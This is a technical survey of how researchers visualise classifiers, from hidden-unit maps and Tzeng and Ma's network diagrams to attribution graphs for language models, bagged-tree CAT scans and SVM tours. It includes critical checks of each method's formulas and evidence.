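Sigmoid activations lie between 0 and 1, so the points for two hidden units fall inside a square, for three inside a cube, and for more inside a hypercube. Each corner is one combination of units that are fully on or fully off. Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, laid out these corners as a lattice on the page and projected the training cases onto it. The plot's axes are more meaningful than principal components because a reader can name the units that are on at each corner.

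Duch tried the method on parity problems, in which the output depends on whether the number of 1s is odd (exclusive-or is the two-input version). The networks used radial basis functions, hidden units that respond most strongly to cases near a particular point. A network's settings limit which parts of the hypercube its cases can reach, and Duch called the reachable parts admissible spaces. In the OR and AND network, the corner (0, 1) is outside the admissible space because no input turns AND on and leaves OR off.

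The number of corners doubles with each added unit, reaching 1,024 at ten units. Tzeng and Ma objected that the method leaves out the connections.

A year earlier, in *Coloring black boxes* (2003), Duch had mapped the outputs instead. Each class gets a corner of a polygon, and a case lies closer to a corner the more strongly the network assigns it to that class. In a good solution, large clusters surround the corners without overlapping, and no cases lie near the centre. Duch did not want every case exactly on a corner, because the network would then be overconfident. The plot loses some information. With four classes on a square, a case split evenly between either pair of opposite corners lands in the centre, so the plot cannot show which pair it is.

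### Testing the maps on a network that reads

Bullinaria checked several of these techniques on a network whose behaviour he already knew. The network resembled NETtalk but had 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed. It pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, including the irregular ones.

Clustering the averages for 65 pairings of letters and sounds gave a sensible tree, much like NETtalk's. But the tree for individual words was misleading. It placed "give" beside "gibe" and "pint" beside "tint", although the network gave each word the right vowel. A reader would have concluded that the network had learned the rule about a final "e" and missed the exceptions. This happened partly because the distances between points were all similar, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for a sample of words with "i". Points in a space with hundreds of dimensions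 tend to spread out evenly, and a clustering algorithm will still build a tree from them.

Principal components did no better on the exceptions. The first two components held about 17% of the variance, so a plot of them discards most of what separates the words. Multidimensional scaling kept more. It arranges points on the page so that the order of their distances matches the original order as closely as possible. For the 65 averages, the rank correlation between distances on the page and in the full space was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two components. The match got worse as the number of points grew.

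Discriminant analysis gave the most worrying result. The analyst specifies the groups in advance, and the method finds the projection that best separates them. Wiles and Ollila (1992), in *Intersecting regions*, had applied it to networks that combine features of a visual scene. Bullinaria used it on 160 words with a long or short "i" and got perfect separation. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random and got perfect separation again. With 300 dimensions and only 160 points, some direction will separate almost any two groups. An analyst can run the same check by shuffling the class labels and repeating the projection. If the shuffled groups also separate, the original picture is not evidence about the network.

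Like a ranking by first-layer weights alone, all of these methods ignore the output weights. To fix this, Bullinaria used the output weights as the directions of projection. For each sound, he took the weighted sum that the output unit computes before its sigmoid, and plotted the sum for long "i" against the sum for short "i". Every word then fell on the correct side of the border. The words nearest the border included "pint", "hive" and "wind", as one would expect, since their spelling allows for both sounds. The method is this simple only if there is one hidden layer and each class has its own output unit.

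### Maps of deep networks

The networks of the 2010s had several hidden layers with hundreds or thousands of units each, which made analysts more dependent on projection. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber and colleagues, used t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it, though it represents long distances less accurately. To measure how well a map separated the classes, they calculated the share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belonged to the same class as the point. They called the average of these shares the neighbourhood hit.

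They also mapped the network before training, a control missing from Elman's study. On 2,000 images of handwritten digits, a map of the last hidden layer had a neighbourhood hit of 83.78% with random weights and 98.36% after training. A map of the raw pixels scored 89.12%. Most of the separation in the trained map was therefore already in the images. On photographs of house numbers, which are much harder, the same kind of network went from 20.94% before training to 67% after, so training accounted for most of the separation.

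The choice of layer affects the map. In the house-number network, the first hidden layer scored 52.78%. *ActiVis* (2017), a tool for exploring very large networks, also showed clusters that were more distinct in layers closer to the output. Late layers are best for finding classes that the network confuses, and early layers for finding what it has not yet separated.

The best finding also came from the house numbers, where each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on a light background and one of light digits on a dark background. Rauber and colleagues reasoned that this difference did not help to recognise digits, so they converted the images to outlines and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, from 77.38%, in a fully connected network, and by 0.65 points, from 93.76%, in a convolutional network, which scans an image with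 small filters. Researchers already knew that adjusting the contrast of these images sometimes helps, but the map gave a reason and led to a prediction that was tested and confirmed, which few pictures in this literature have done.

A web summary of *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* says the network learned to separate light digits from dark ones. But the two kinds differ in nearly every pixel, so the network may only have preserved a separation already present in the input. The summary also recommends more training examples of the digit 4, because the points for that digit spread apart less cleanly during training. The paper is more cautious, warning that t-SNE can produce different outliers from different starting positions and advising readers to measure the quality of a projection before trusting it. It adds that clear separation on a map implies an easy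 problem, though a problem may also be easy when the separation is poor.

The same data can produce a map of the units. Rauber and colleagues treated two units as close if their activations rose and fell together, or in opposite directions, across the images. The units most useful for recognising the digit 8 were scattered over the map before training and close together afterwards.

### The grand tour

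Every method so far produces a still picture from one chosen angle. The grand tour, a projection method from the 1980s, smoothly rotates the points in the full space so that the viewer eventually sees the data from every side. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applies it to networks that classify small images into ten classes.

They argue mainly for linear projection, in which each unit has an arrow on the page and the position of a case is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by that unit's activation. If a case moves, its activations have changed. In t-SNE and in UMAP, a newer method of the same kind, each position depends on all the other points, so a change in one class can move every point.

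One of Li and colleagues' networks recognised eight of the ten digits early in training, but started recognising 1 only at epoch 14 and 7 only at epoch 21 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). In a fixed linear projection of the output layer, 1 and 7 each visibly jump to their own corner. In the t-SNE and UMAP maps, these changes are hard to find even for someone who knows where to look. Those maps also kept rearranging themselves after epoch 30, when the network had nearly stopped changing. Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, also complained that such projections often lack a stable space in which to compare observations. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary line chart of the error for each digit would also have shown the jumps, though someone would have had to think of drawing it.

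The lost distances also matter when studying which classes a network confuses. On pictures of clothing, the network mixed up sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A linear projection with one class at each corner of a triangle put most of the doubtful cases along the edges, so the network's output was usually split between two kinds of shoe. For pullovers, coats and shirts, the cases filled the inside of the triangle, so the output was split among all three. The t-SNE map showed the three kinds of shoe as separate clusters, although the network did not keep them apart. UMAP kept them together but did not show whether cases lay along an edge or in the middle of the triangle.

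Li and colleagues also altered 89 images of the digit 8 until the network classified them as 0. In the output layer, the altered images had a high score for 0, like real zeros. One step earlier, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, they formed a separate sheet close to the boundary between the two classes, which a map of the output layer alone would not have shown.

The tour takes time to watch, and a thousand units offer far more angles than anyone will watch. Principal components don't solve this for the output layer, because the spread is about equal in many directions and the first two components are hardly better than the third. Li and colleagues concede that non-linear methods make better use of two dimensions when the aim is to find clusters. They suggest using a non-linear method to reduce a large layer to a manageable number of dimensions, then exploring those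 with the tour. Any distortion from the non-linear step would carry over into the animation.

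## Drawing a network as selected data pass through it

Tzeng and Ma wanted one picture to show both the connections, which a map of hidden activations leaves out, and the data, which a weight diagram leaves out. They kept the familiar diagram of circles and lines but made its widths, sizes and colours depend on cases that the user selects. They tried this on a set of networks that classified the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in an MRI scan of a head, and on another network that filtered spam.

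Eleven numbers described each voxel in the scan: its brightness, its gradient magnitude (how sharply the brightness changes there), the brightness of its six neighbours, and its x, y and z position. The user marked some examples of brain and of other material. The network trained on those examples and then classified the whole scan.

### Selecting one voxel

When the user picks a voxel in a slice of the scan, the program redraws the diagram for it. It colours the input and output circles by value, from blue for low through yellow to pink for high. The width of the line from an input to a hidden unit depends on that line's weight multiplied by the weight from the hidden unit to the output. In the small network with hidden units A and B, this product is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the line from input 1 to A and 2 × 3 = 6 for the line from input 2 to B. The line from input 1 to A, previously thick, is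 now thin because it hardly affects the output.

Tzeng and Ma picked a voxel at the lower left of a slice. The output's colour marked it as outside the brain, and the widest lines came from its position and brightness. For a voxel inside the brain, almost every input except the gradient magnitude had wide lines. They presented this as one trained network behaving differently on different inputs. But the printed rule sets a line's width from the product of two weights, which is the same for every voxel, so only the colours could change. The program must have let the voxel's values affect the widths in a way the paper doesn't describe.

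### Selecting a set of cases

The user can also select a region of the scan, a batch of emails or the whole data set.

1. For each input i, it computes the mean Mᵢ and the standard deviation over the selected cases.
2. It divides every weight leaving that input by the mean, which gives Wᵢⱼ/Mᵢ.
3. It puts these adjusted weights into Garson's formula to get each input's share of each hidden unit. The share sets the width of the line between them, and lines below a threshold disappear.
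4. The input's overall Garson share sets the size of its circle.
5. It colours the circle according to the mean and standard deviation.
6. It feeds the means through the network as if they were a single case, so that hidden unit j has the activation Hⱼ = s(ΣᵢWᵢⱼMᵢ). The size of that unit's circle is its share of the total activation, Hⱼ/ΣₖHₖ.

The paper is inconsistent about the colours. In the text, red increases with the mean and green increases as the standard deviation falls, so an input that is high in all the selected cases would be yellow. But in the caption to the colour table and in the spam example, such an input is red.

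### Testing the formulas

Step 2 divides each weight by its input's mean to correct for the inputs' different scales. Suppose input 1 has a mean of 0.1 and a weight of 10 into a hidden unit, and input 2 has a mean of 1 and a weight of 1. On average each adds 1 to the unit's sum, so their lines should be equally wide. Division gives 10/0.1 = 100 and 1/1 = 1, so input 1 gets 99% of the total width. The raw weights would have given it 91%, so the correction makes the error worse. Multiplying each weight by the mean instead gives both lines a width of 1. Division also fails when the mean is 0, as with a word that none of the selected emails contains.

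The text may be wrong here, and the program may have multiplied instead of divided. The published pictures don't show which it did. In the spam network, "http" occurred in nearly all the spam but had a smaller circle than "free" or "need". Tzeng and Ma explained that ordinary emails often contain "http" too. That is plausible, but dividing by a large mean would also have shrunk the circle.

Multiplying the weight by the input's mean can also mislead, because it measures the input's contribution relative to zero. If the z position runs from −1 to 1 and the user selects the whole scan, the mean is about 0, so position appears to contribute nothing, however much it affects individual voxels. Multiplying the weight by the input's standard deviation, which the program already computes for the colours, would show how much the input makes the sum vary across the selected cases.

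Step 6 ignores the output weights. Tzeng and Ma justify it by stating that the hidden activations add up to the output once a sigmoid is applied, which is true only if every output weight is 1. In the small network, A feeds the output with weight 0.1 and B with weight 3. If both inputs have a mean of 0.5, the circles come out almost the wrong way round:

| Hidden unit | Activation | Size of circle | Share of the output's sum |
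|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 53% | 4% |
| B | 0.82 | 47% | 96% |

Removing B, the unit with the smaller circle, would lower the output from 0.93 to 0.52, whereas removing A would lower it only to 0.92.

The output weight also cancels out of Garson's formula as they print it, so none of the six steps depends on the output weights. Replacing these weights with random numbers would ruin the classifier but leave the input circles, the hidden circles and the lines between them unchanged.

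The mean case in step 6 may also be unlike any real case. In the exclusive-or problem, selecting the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives a mean of (0.5, 0.5). An AND unit with a steep sigmoid is off at that point, so it is drawn with almost no circle, although it is on for half of the selected cases. Tzeng and Ma knew that the mean represents the selected cases only if they are similar, and they coloured the inputs by standard deviation partly as a warning.

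### The scan of the head

One network separated the head from the rest of the scan. When all the training examples of the head were selected, brightness was the most important input, which is plausible because a simple brightness rule can separate a head from its background. A second network detected boundaries between materials, where the gradient magnitude is high. For that network, the gradient and the neighbours mattered most. Both rankings match what an expert would expect, so they are a reasonable but undemanding check on the drawing.

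Tzeng and Ma removed four hidden units with low importance from the trained boundary network. Classification then took 15% less computation, and the result differed from the original by only about 0.5%. This could work despite the fault in step 6, because a unit whose activation is near 0 adds little to the output unless its output weight is very large. Pruning by circle size is therefore more likely to keep a useless unit than to remove a useful one.

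It is still unclear how much the drawing helped. Many networks have units to spare, like the one that Streeter pruned because of a bug, so removing four units at random would have been an informative comparison. A difference of 0.5% from the original result measures how closely the two networks agree, so the smaller one could be slightly more or less accurate.

Tzeng and Ma checked the ranking of the inputs more directly with a network for brain tissue that had 11 inputs and 20 hidden units. Every line from brightness and gradient magnitude was invisible because it fell below the threshold. They trained networks on different subsets of the inputs and plotted the mean squared error during training. With only brightness and gradient, the error levelled off at a high value, so more training would not have helped. Adding the neighbours reduced the error, but it stayed well above the error with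 all the inputs. Leaving out brightness, or both brightness and gradient, made little difference as long as the neighbours and position were included.

This is the best evidence in the paper, since the curves don't rely on the drawing's formulas and could have contradicted it. However, they show how well a new network can do without an input, while the drawing shows how one trained network uses that input. The two can differ when inputs overlap, as they do here, because the gradient can be calculated from the neighbours.

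Tzeng and Ma found that the ranking of the inputs changed with the size of the network. With few hidden units, brightness and gradient were more important than the neighbours. A larger network could learn texture and gradient from the neighbours, so the brightness and gradient inputs mattered less. A small circle for gradient magnitude therefore doesn't mean that the gradient is irrelevant to finding the brain.

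### The spam filter

Tzeng and Ma trained the spam network on 400 emails, 117 of them spam, and kept another 200 for testing. The network's 82 inputs represented words and phrases. For the drawing, they selected some of the spam emails from the training set.

The circles for "free" and "need" were large. The circle for "information" was very small, because the word was about equally frequent in spam and ordinary email. "Problem" had a medium-sized green circle and was absent from most of the spam. These results are sensible, but much of this could be learned by counting words in spam and ordinary email. Tzeng and Ma report no check like the error curves for these words. The network had about 20 first-layer weights for every training email, so many different sets of weights could probably fit the data, and another training run might rank the words differently.

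With 8,200 lines between the inputs and the hidden units, the diagram was too cluttered to study. Tzeng and Ma moved the input circles to a separate panel, with words that are rare in spam on the left, common ones on the right, and the standard deviation on the vertical axis. The panel is easy to read, but it leaves out the hidden layer and all the connections. Each circle's position and colour come from the emails, and only its size depends on the weights.

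### Uncertain cases

Tzeng and Ma's other displays focus on uncertain cases, where the network's output is neither high nor low. One is a parallel coordinates plot, an established technique that gives each input its own vertical axis and draws each case as a line crossing every axis at the case's value for that input. Tzeng and Ma put the network's output on the last axis and coloured the uncertain cases dark blue.

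In the brain task, the dark blue lines all crossed the z axis near the top. In a second plot, which showed only the training examples, the lines all crossed near the bottom. The user had marked no examples from the top end and needed to add some. Comparing each input's range in the training set with its range in the whole scan would also have revealed the gap, but the plot connects the gap to the network's difficulties. The plot also doesn't use weights, so it avoids the faults in the formulas and would work for any classifier that outputs a score.

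The method can miss gaps, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. With a large weight on z, for example, it could have been confident about every voxel at the top of the head and misclassified many of them. The lines for the misclassified voxels would have had the same colour as the lines for the correct ones.

They also coloured the scan, using pink and blue for voxels that the network was sure about and green or yellow for uncertain ones. When they rendered the volume, a thin layer of false uncertainty covered the whole brain, because the renderer was blending neighbouring pink and blue voxels into the green and yellow at the middle of the colour scale. They fixed this by taking the colour at each point from the voxel one step behind it, at right angles to the surface.

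### Attribution graphs for language models

Twenty years later, researchers were drawing the responses of much larger networks to one input at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method developed at Anthropic for drawing attribution graphs. Each graph shows the steps a language model takes from a particular prompt to its next token, which is a word or part of a word.

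The biggest difference from Tzeng and Ma's diagrams is the units. A language model has many layers of hidden units, usually called neurons, along with attention layers that carry information between token positions. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so a drawing of them is hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the neuron layers using a much larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

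The substitute is imperfect. In a smaller research model, replacing the neurons with features left the most likely next token unchanged for about half of the test prompts. To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference exactly, and they freeze the attention patterns at the values they have for that prompt. Each feature's input is then a plain sum, and the line from a source s to a target t has the strength

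A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between them. This is the multiplication that step 2 of Tzeng and Ma's procedure needed. The lines into a feature add up to its total input, so a reader can check how much of that input the drawing includes.

To decide what to leave out, the program scales the absolute strengths of the lines into each node so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies these shares along every path to the output and adds the products. In the small network with both inputs set to 1, input 1 supplies 80% of A's sum and 33% of B's. A supplies 3.4% of the output's sum and B supplies 96.6%. The influence of input 1 is therefore 0.8 × 0.034 + 0.33 × 0.966 ≈ 0.35, and that of input 2 is 0.65. Garson's method gives the same shares when it keeps the output weight, but here they apply only to this case. If input 2 is 0, for example,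 input 1 has all the influence.

With the default settings, this pruning keeps about one node in ten and one line in 500. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the pruned graph had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines, more than the spam diagram that Tzeng and Ma found too cluttered. To make such graphs easier to read, Ameisen and colleagues use an interactive display in which a user follows one path at a time, and they group related features by hand.

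Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for drawing these graphs for models whose weights are public. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the same formula to models that handle images as well as text. It dropped every line whose value fell below a fixed threshold, much as Tzeng and Ma had done.

Attribution graphs also give a new reason to draw a network with data passing through it. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of them led to features with no clear connection to games. Millions of features share the same limited channel, so two of them can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model to study such weights,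 which are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or even harm it. A weight diagram would show them as thick lines, but they disappear from a graph for a single prompt whenever the source feature is inactive.

### Testing a graph by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own. Researchers test the graph by changing feature activations in the original model and checking whether the effects match it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which together with "capital" led to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals.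 Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

A graph for a rhyming couplet led to a more surprising prediction. In the graph, features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Changing these features altered the final word, but only when the researchers changed them at the line break.

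Tzeng and Ma also intervened when they removed four hidden units, but this tested only whether the units with small circles were dispensable. It could not show that the thick lines carried what the drawing implied. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers had a specific prediction for each group of features, and they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

The predictions are more accurate about the direction of a change than about its details. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the ones column. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph and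 the effect of switching the earlier one off. The errors grew with the number of layers between the change and the measurement.

Some of the tests are also easier to pass than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. Lindsey and colleagues say their procedure guarantees some of the effects on intermediate features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

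Freezing the attention patterns removes part of the explanation. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which attention picks out the word that followed "Aunt" before. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

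Inactive features are missing too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. The model answers partly because these features are inactive, but an activation of 0 makes every outgoing line 0. Tzeng and Ma's spam diagram has the same gap, even with multiplication in step 2. A word absent from an email adds nothing to any sum, although its absence may be why the email looks like spam.

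### Features or neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether the substitute units are necessary in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, chooses between "is" and "are". For each neuron, they took the difference between its activations for "The parents" and "The parent" and multiplied it by how strongly the neuron affects the choice of verb. They compared activations between paired sentences rather than with zero, so a neuron that is inactive in one sentence can still get a high score.

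They then tested whether the highest-scoring neurons were sufficient and necessary for the model to prefer the right verb. If they are sufficient, setting all the other neurons to their average activations should leave that preference intact. If they are also necessary, setting only the chosen neurons to their averages should destroy it. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly. Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about state capitals and found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

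Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) went further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, arguing that neurons are suitable units in general. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and recommended watching data flow through the network's own units.

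In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of several models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs of the transcoder, so part of an attribution graph may depend on the transcoder's random starting weights even when the language model stays the same. This kind of instability was already a problem for weight diagrams.

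Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. A graph of neurons shows the model's own parts, but it may contain no single neuron for a phrase such as "Aunt Sally".

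## Drawing the decision regions of bagged trees

Rao and Potts directly drew how bagged trees divide up the input space. A collection of fifty trees has no single diagram. Each tree is readable on its own, but the trees predict by voting, and displays of the individual trees don't show the regions that result from the vote.

### The CAT scan

Rao and Potts named their display the "classification aggregation tablet scan", or CAT scan. It is a grid of small images whose axes are the classifier's two inputs. The columns run from one tree to fifty, which shows the cumulative effect of bagging. Edward Tufte called this kind of layout small multiples, little pictures that share a design and are easy to compare. A program can draw each image by taking the trees' vote at each point on a grid.

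They tried the display on two simulated problems, which they called adjacent oblique clusters and nested oblique clusters. The two classes are slanted clouds of points, side by side in the first problem and one inside the other in the second. A tree's regions have sides parallel to the axes, so the tree can follow a slanted edge only in steps.

In the first row of each scan, the regions are large uniform blocks, as expected of single trees. The bagged boundary also runs parallel to the axes everywhere, but its segments are much shorter, so it can follow a slanted or curved edge closely.

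### Three trees on a square

Rao and Potts explained the shorter segments with some set algebra. Suppose three trees classify points on the unit square as positive or negative. The first predicts positive if x is above 0.5, the second if y is above 0.5, and the third if x and y are both above 0.2. Call their positive regions R₁, R₂ and R₃. A point wins the vote if it lies in at least two of them, so the voted region is

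(R₁ ∩ R₂) ∪ (R₁ ∩ R₃) ∪ (R₂ ∩ R₃)

where ∩ means the overlap of two regions and ∪ means everything that lies in at least one of them. R₁ ∩ R₂ is the upper right quarter of the square. R₁ ∩ R₃ has x above 0.5 and y above 0.2, and R₂ ∩ R₃ has x above 0.2 and y above 0.5. The upper right quarter lies inside both of the others, so it adds nothing.

The edge of the voted region starts at the top of the square at x = 0.2 and drops to (0.2, 0.5). It then goes right to (0.5, 0.5), down to (0.5, 0.2) and right again to the side of the square. This staircase roughly approximates a slanted line. None of the three trees has it alone, since R₁ and R₂ have one straight edge each and R₃ has one corner.

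| Point | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive, 2 to 1 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative, 2 to 1 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive, 3 to 0 |

The algebra explains the shape of the boundary, but it is no use for reading a real collection of trees. With five trees, there are ten overlaps of three trees to join together. With fifty, a clear majority takes 26 trees, and there are about 122 trillion ways to choose them. The program that draws the map counts the votes at each point instead.

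### Why one tree draws a coarser boundary

A single tree could draw the same staircase with four forks. It would first test whether x is above 0.5. If x is above 0.5, it would test whether y is above 0.2. Otherwise, it would test whether x is above 0.2 and then whether y is above 0.5. Rao and Potts accepted that one tree could in principle have the same boundary as a bagged collection, but they argued that in practice it runs out of data.

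Suppose 20 training cases are scattered evenly over the square. The last fork of the single tree applies only where x is between 0.2 and 0.5, so only about six cases determine its threshold of 0.5 for y. A full sample of 20 determines the same threshold in the second tree in the vote. A finer staircase makes the shortage worse, because some of its steps would fall where there are no training cases. Bagging gets its small steps from the overlaps of large regions, each of which is based on plenty of cases.

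Rao and Potts's other argument applies even when there is enough data for all the splits. Analysts control the size of a tree by growing it large and then pruning the splits that add too little. Rao and Potts argued that pruning light enough to keep the fine steps required along the boundary will also keep unnecessary fine splits elsewhere, making the map look like a checkerboard. The trees' vote can be detailed in one part of the square and smooth in another, presumably because the trees rarely agree on their accidental splits.

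In *Why Does Bagging Work?*, presented at the same conference in 1997, Domingos reported an experiment relevant to the shortage of data. He bagged C4.5, a standard tree learner, on 26 data sets, converting each tree into a set of rules. He then had the bagged collection classify a large number of randomly generated cases and trained a single new rule set on them, so that it had as many labelled cases as it could use. On 18 of the 22 data sets where bagging helped, the new rule set made fewer errors than one trained on the original data. On average, it achieved 60% of bagging's improvement.

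So a single model of the same kind can capture much of the benefit if it has enough cases to learn from, which fits Rao and Potts's argument. The only new information in the extra cases was the collection's predictions. But the new rule set was more complex than the original on every data set, typically by a factor of 2 to 6.

Domingos interpreted this differently. He thought that bagging works at least partly by correcting tree learners' excessive preference for simple models. He also tested a rival explanation from Bayesian statistics, in which each tree is a guess at the one true model and the vote approximates an average over all such guesses. If that were right, giving more weight to the trees that fit the training data better should have improved the predictions, but it made them worse on most of the data sets.

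*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) explained this result with an example much like the three trees. The models are three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class if it is inside at least two of them. An equal vote is always right. Bayesian averaging assumes that one circle produced all the data, so as the data accumulate, it gives nearly all the weight to whichever circle fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls. Minka concluded that combining models helps by making new shapes available.

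In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) emphasized the instability of hard decisions, such as a tree's fork, which sends cases just above and just below a threshold to different branches. They proved that bagging smooths these decisions and so reduces variance, the part of the error that depends on which training sample was drawn. For example, if the threshold falls anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the sample, the share of trees voting positive rises gradually across that range instead of jumping at one point.

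One would expect a finer staircase under any of these accounts except the Bayesian one. The CAT scan shows how the boundary improves, but one can't tell from it whether the cause is a correction for simplicity or a reduction in variance.

### Many inputs and the black box

Rao and Potts concluded from the simulated examples that bagging "is not a black box". They saw it as one of a family of flexible classifiers whose boundaries can be slanted or curved. Their conclusion is reasonable when there are only two inputs, since the map then shows every prediction the bagged trees can make. But the map doesn't show why the trees make those predictions. If 31 of 50 trees put a point in the positive class, they may do so because of different splits.

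Voting among the trees creates small regions from the overlaps of larger ones, whether there are two inputs or thirty. But with thirty, an analyst can't look at the boundary to see where it is fine or coarse, or which inputs it depends on.

Rewriting the vote as one tree would make a map unnecessary. Domingos described an exact method, which attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. For the three trees on the square, which have two, two and three leaves, this produces 12 leaves, although five are enough to draw the staircase. Fifty trees with ten leaves each would produce 10⁵⁰ leaves. Domingos's rule sets are far smaller, but they are only approximations and still several times as complex as an ordinary rule set.

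An experiment by Dhar and Cherkassky, in *Visualization and Interpretation of SVM Classifiers*, suggests that such imitations get worse as the number of inputs grows. They trained decision trees to imitate support vector machines, adding 1,000 artificial cases near the support vectors. On a simulated problem with two inputs, the machine misclassified 5.20% of the test cases and the tree 5.25%. On handwritten 5s and 8s, with 784 pixels as inputs, the errors were 1.23% and 6.48%, though more artificial cases might have narrowed that gap. Two machines with the same validation error on the two-input problem also led to trees with very different rules, so a reader who saw only one tree could have taken its rules too seriously.

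Their claim is therefore better supported for bagging in general than for any particular bagged model with many inputs. Rao and Potts considered only problems with two inputs and two classes. They wrote that the CAT scan could in principle be extended with something like the grand tour, but that this would take much more computation. Researchers who worked on support vector machines had to deal with this problem from the start, because their data usually had more than two inputs.

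### Turning the boundary edge-on

In *Gaining insights into support vector machine pattern classifiers using projection-based tour methods* (2001), Caragea, Cook and Honavar applied tours to support vector machines with linear kernels on data with eight inputs. In *Visualization in Classification Problems* (2004), Cook, Caragea and Honavar explained how to draw the boundary in such a tour. The program generates a grid of artificial points throughout the data space and keeps those very close to the hyperplane. It plots them as small squares among the real cases, and it circles the support vectors. The user then rotates the view by hand, bringing in one input at a time, until the squares, seen edge-on, form a line.

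For a linear kernel, the program could calculate that view immediately from the weights. Users turn the picture by hand to see what each input contributes and whether a simpler boundary would work as well.

The data were 572 Italian olive oils, described by the percentages of eight fatty acids. A support vector machine separated the southern oils from the rest perfectly, using a combination of several acids. A plot of one of these, eicosenoic acid, showed that it was enough on its own, since its lowest value among the southern oils was more than three times its highest value among the others. The machine's rule was therefore more complicated than necessary, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

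Oleic acid had a small weight in separating the Sardinian oils from the northern ones, so Cook and colleagues assumed that it mattered mainly through its correlation with linoleic acid. When they rotated the view, they saw that the boundary did depend on oleic acid. They also noticed that the boundary was too close to the northern oils. Surprised, they rechecked their calculations several times, but the result did not change. They suggested shifting the boundary towards the middle of the gap, and showed that a weighted sum of just linoleic and arachidic acids would separate the two groups.

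In the tour of the southern oils, those from Sicily overlapped with those from the three other areas in almost every view. Informal enquiries suggested that Sicilian producers import olives from neighbouring areas, so Cook and colleagues recommended excluding Sicily from the analysis. This explanation is plausible, but informal enquiries are weak grounds for removing the class that is hardest to predict.

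A tour also depends on someone finding the right view. Cook and colleagues might have concluded from graphics alone that the three northern areas were inseparable. The support vector machine separated them perfectly, but they had to follow its weights to find a projection that showed the separation. Dhar and Cherkassky objected that manual tours demand a lot of the analyst unless the data are simple or the analyst already knows the subject well.

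Caragea, Cook and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Methods for Examining SVM Classifiers*, used tours to find outliers and, together with cross-validation, to choose an SVM's settings. According to Khatami and Schultz, they also compared boundaries trained on random subsets of the data. This comparison is worth making before interpreting any boundary, because if the boundary's angle changes a lot when a few cases are left out, the angle in one picture is mostly due to chance in the sample.

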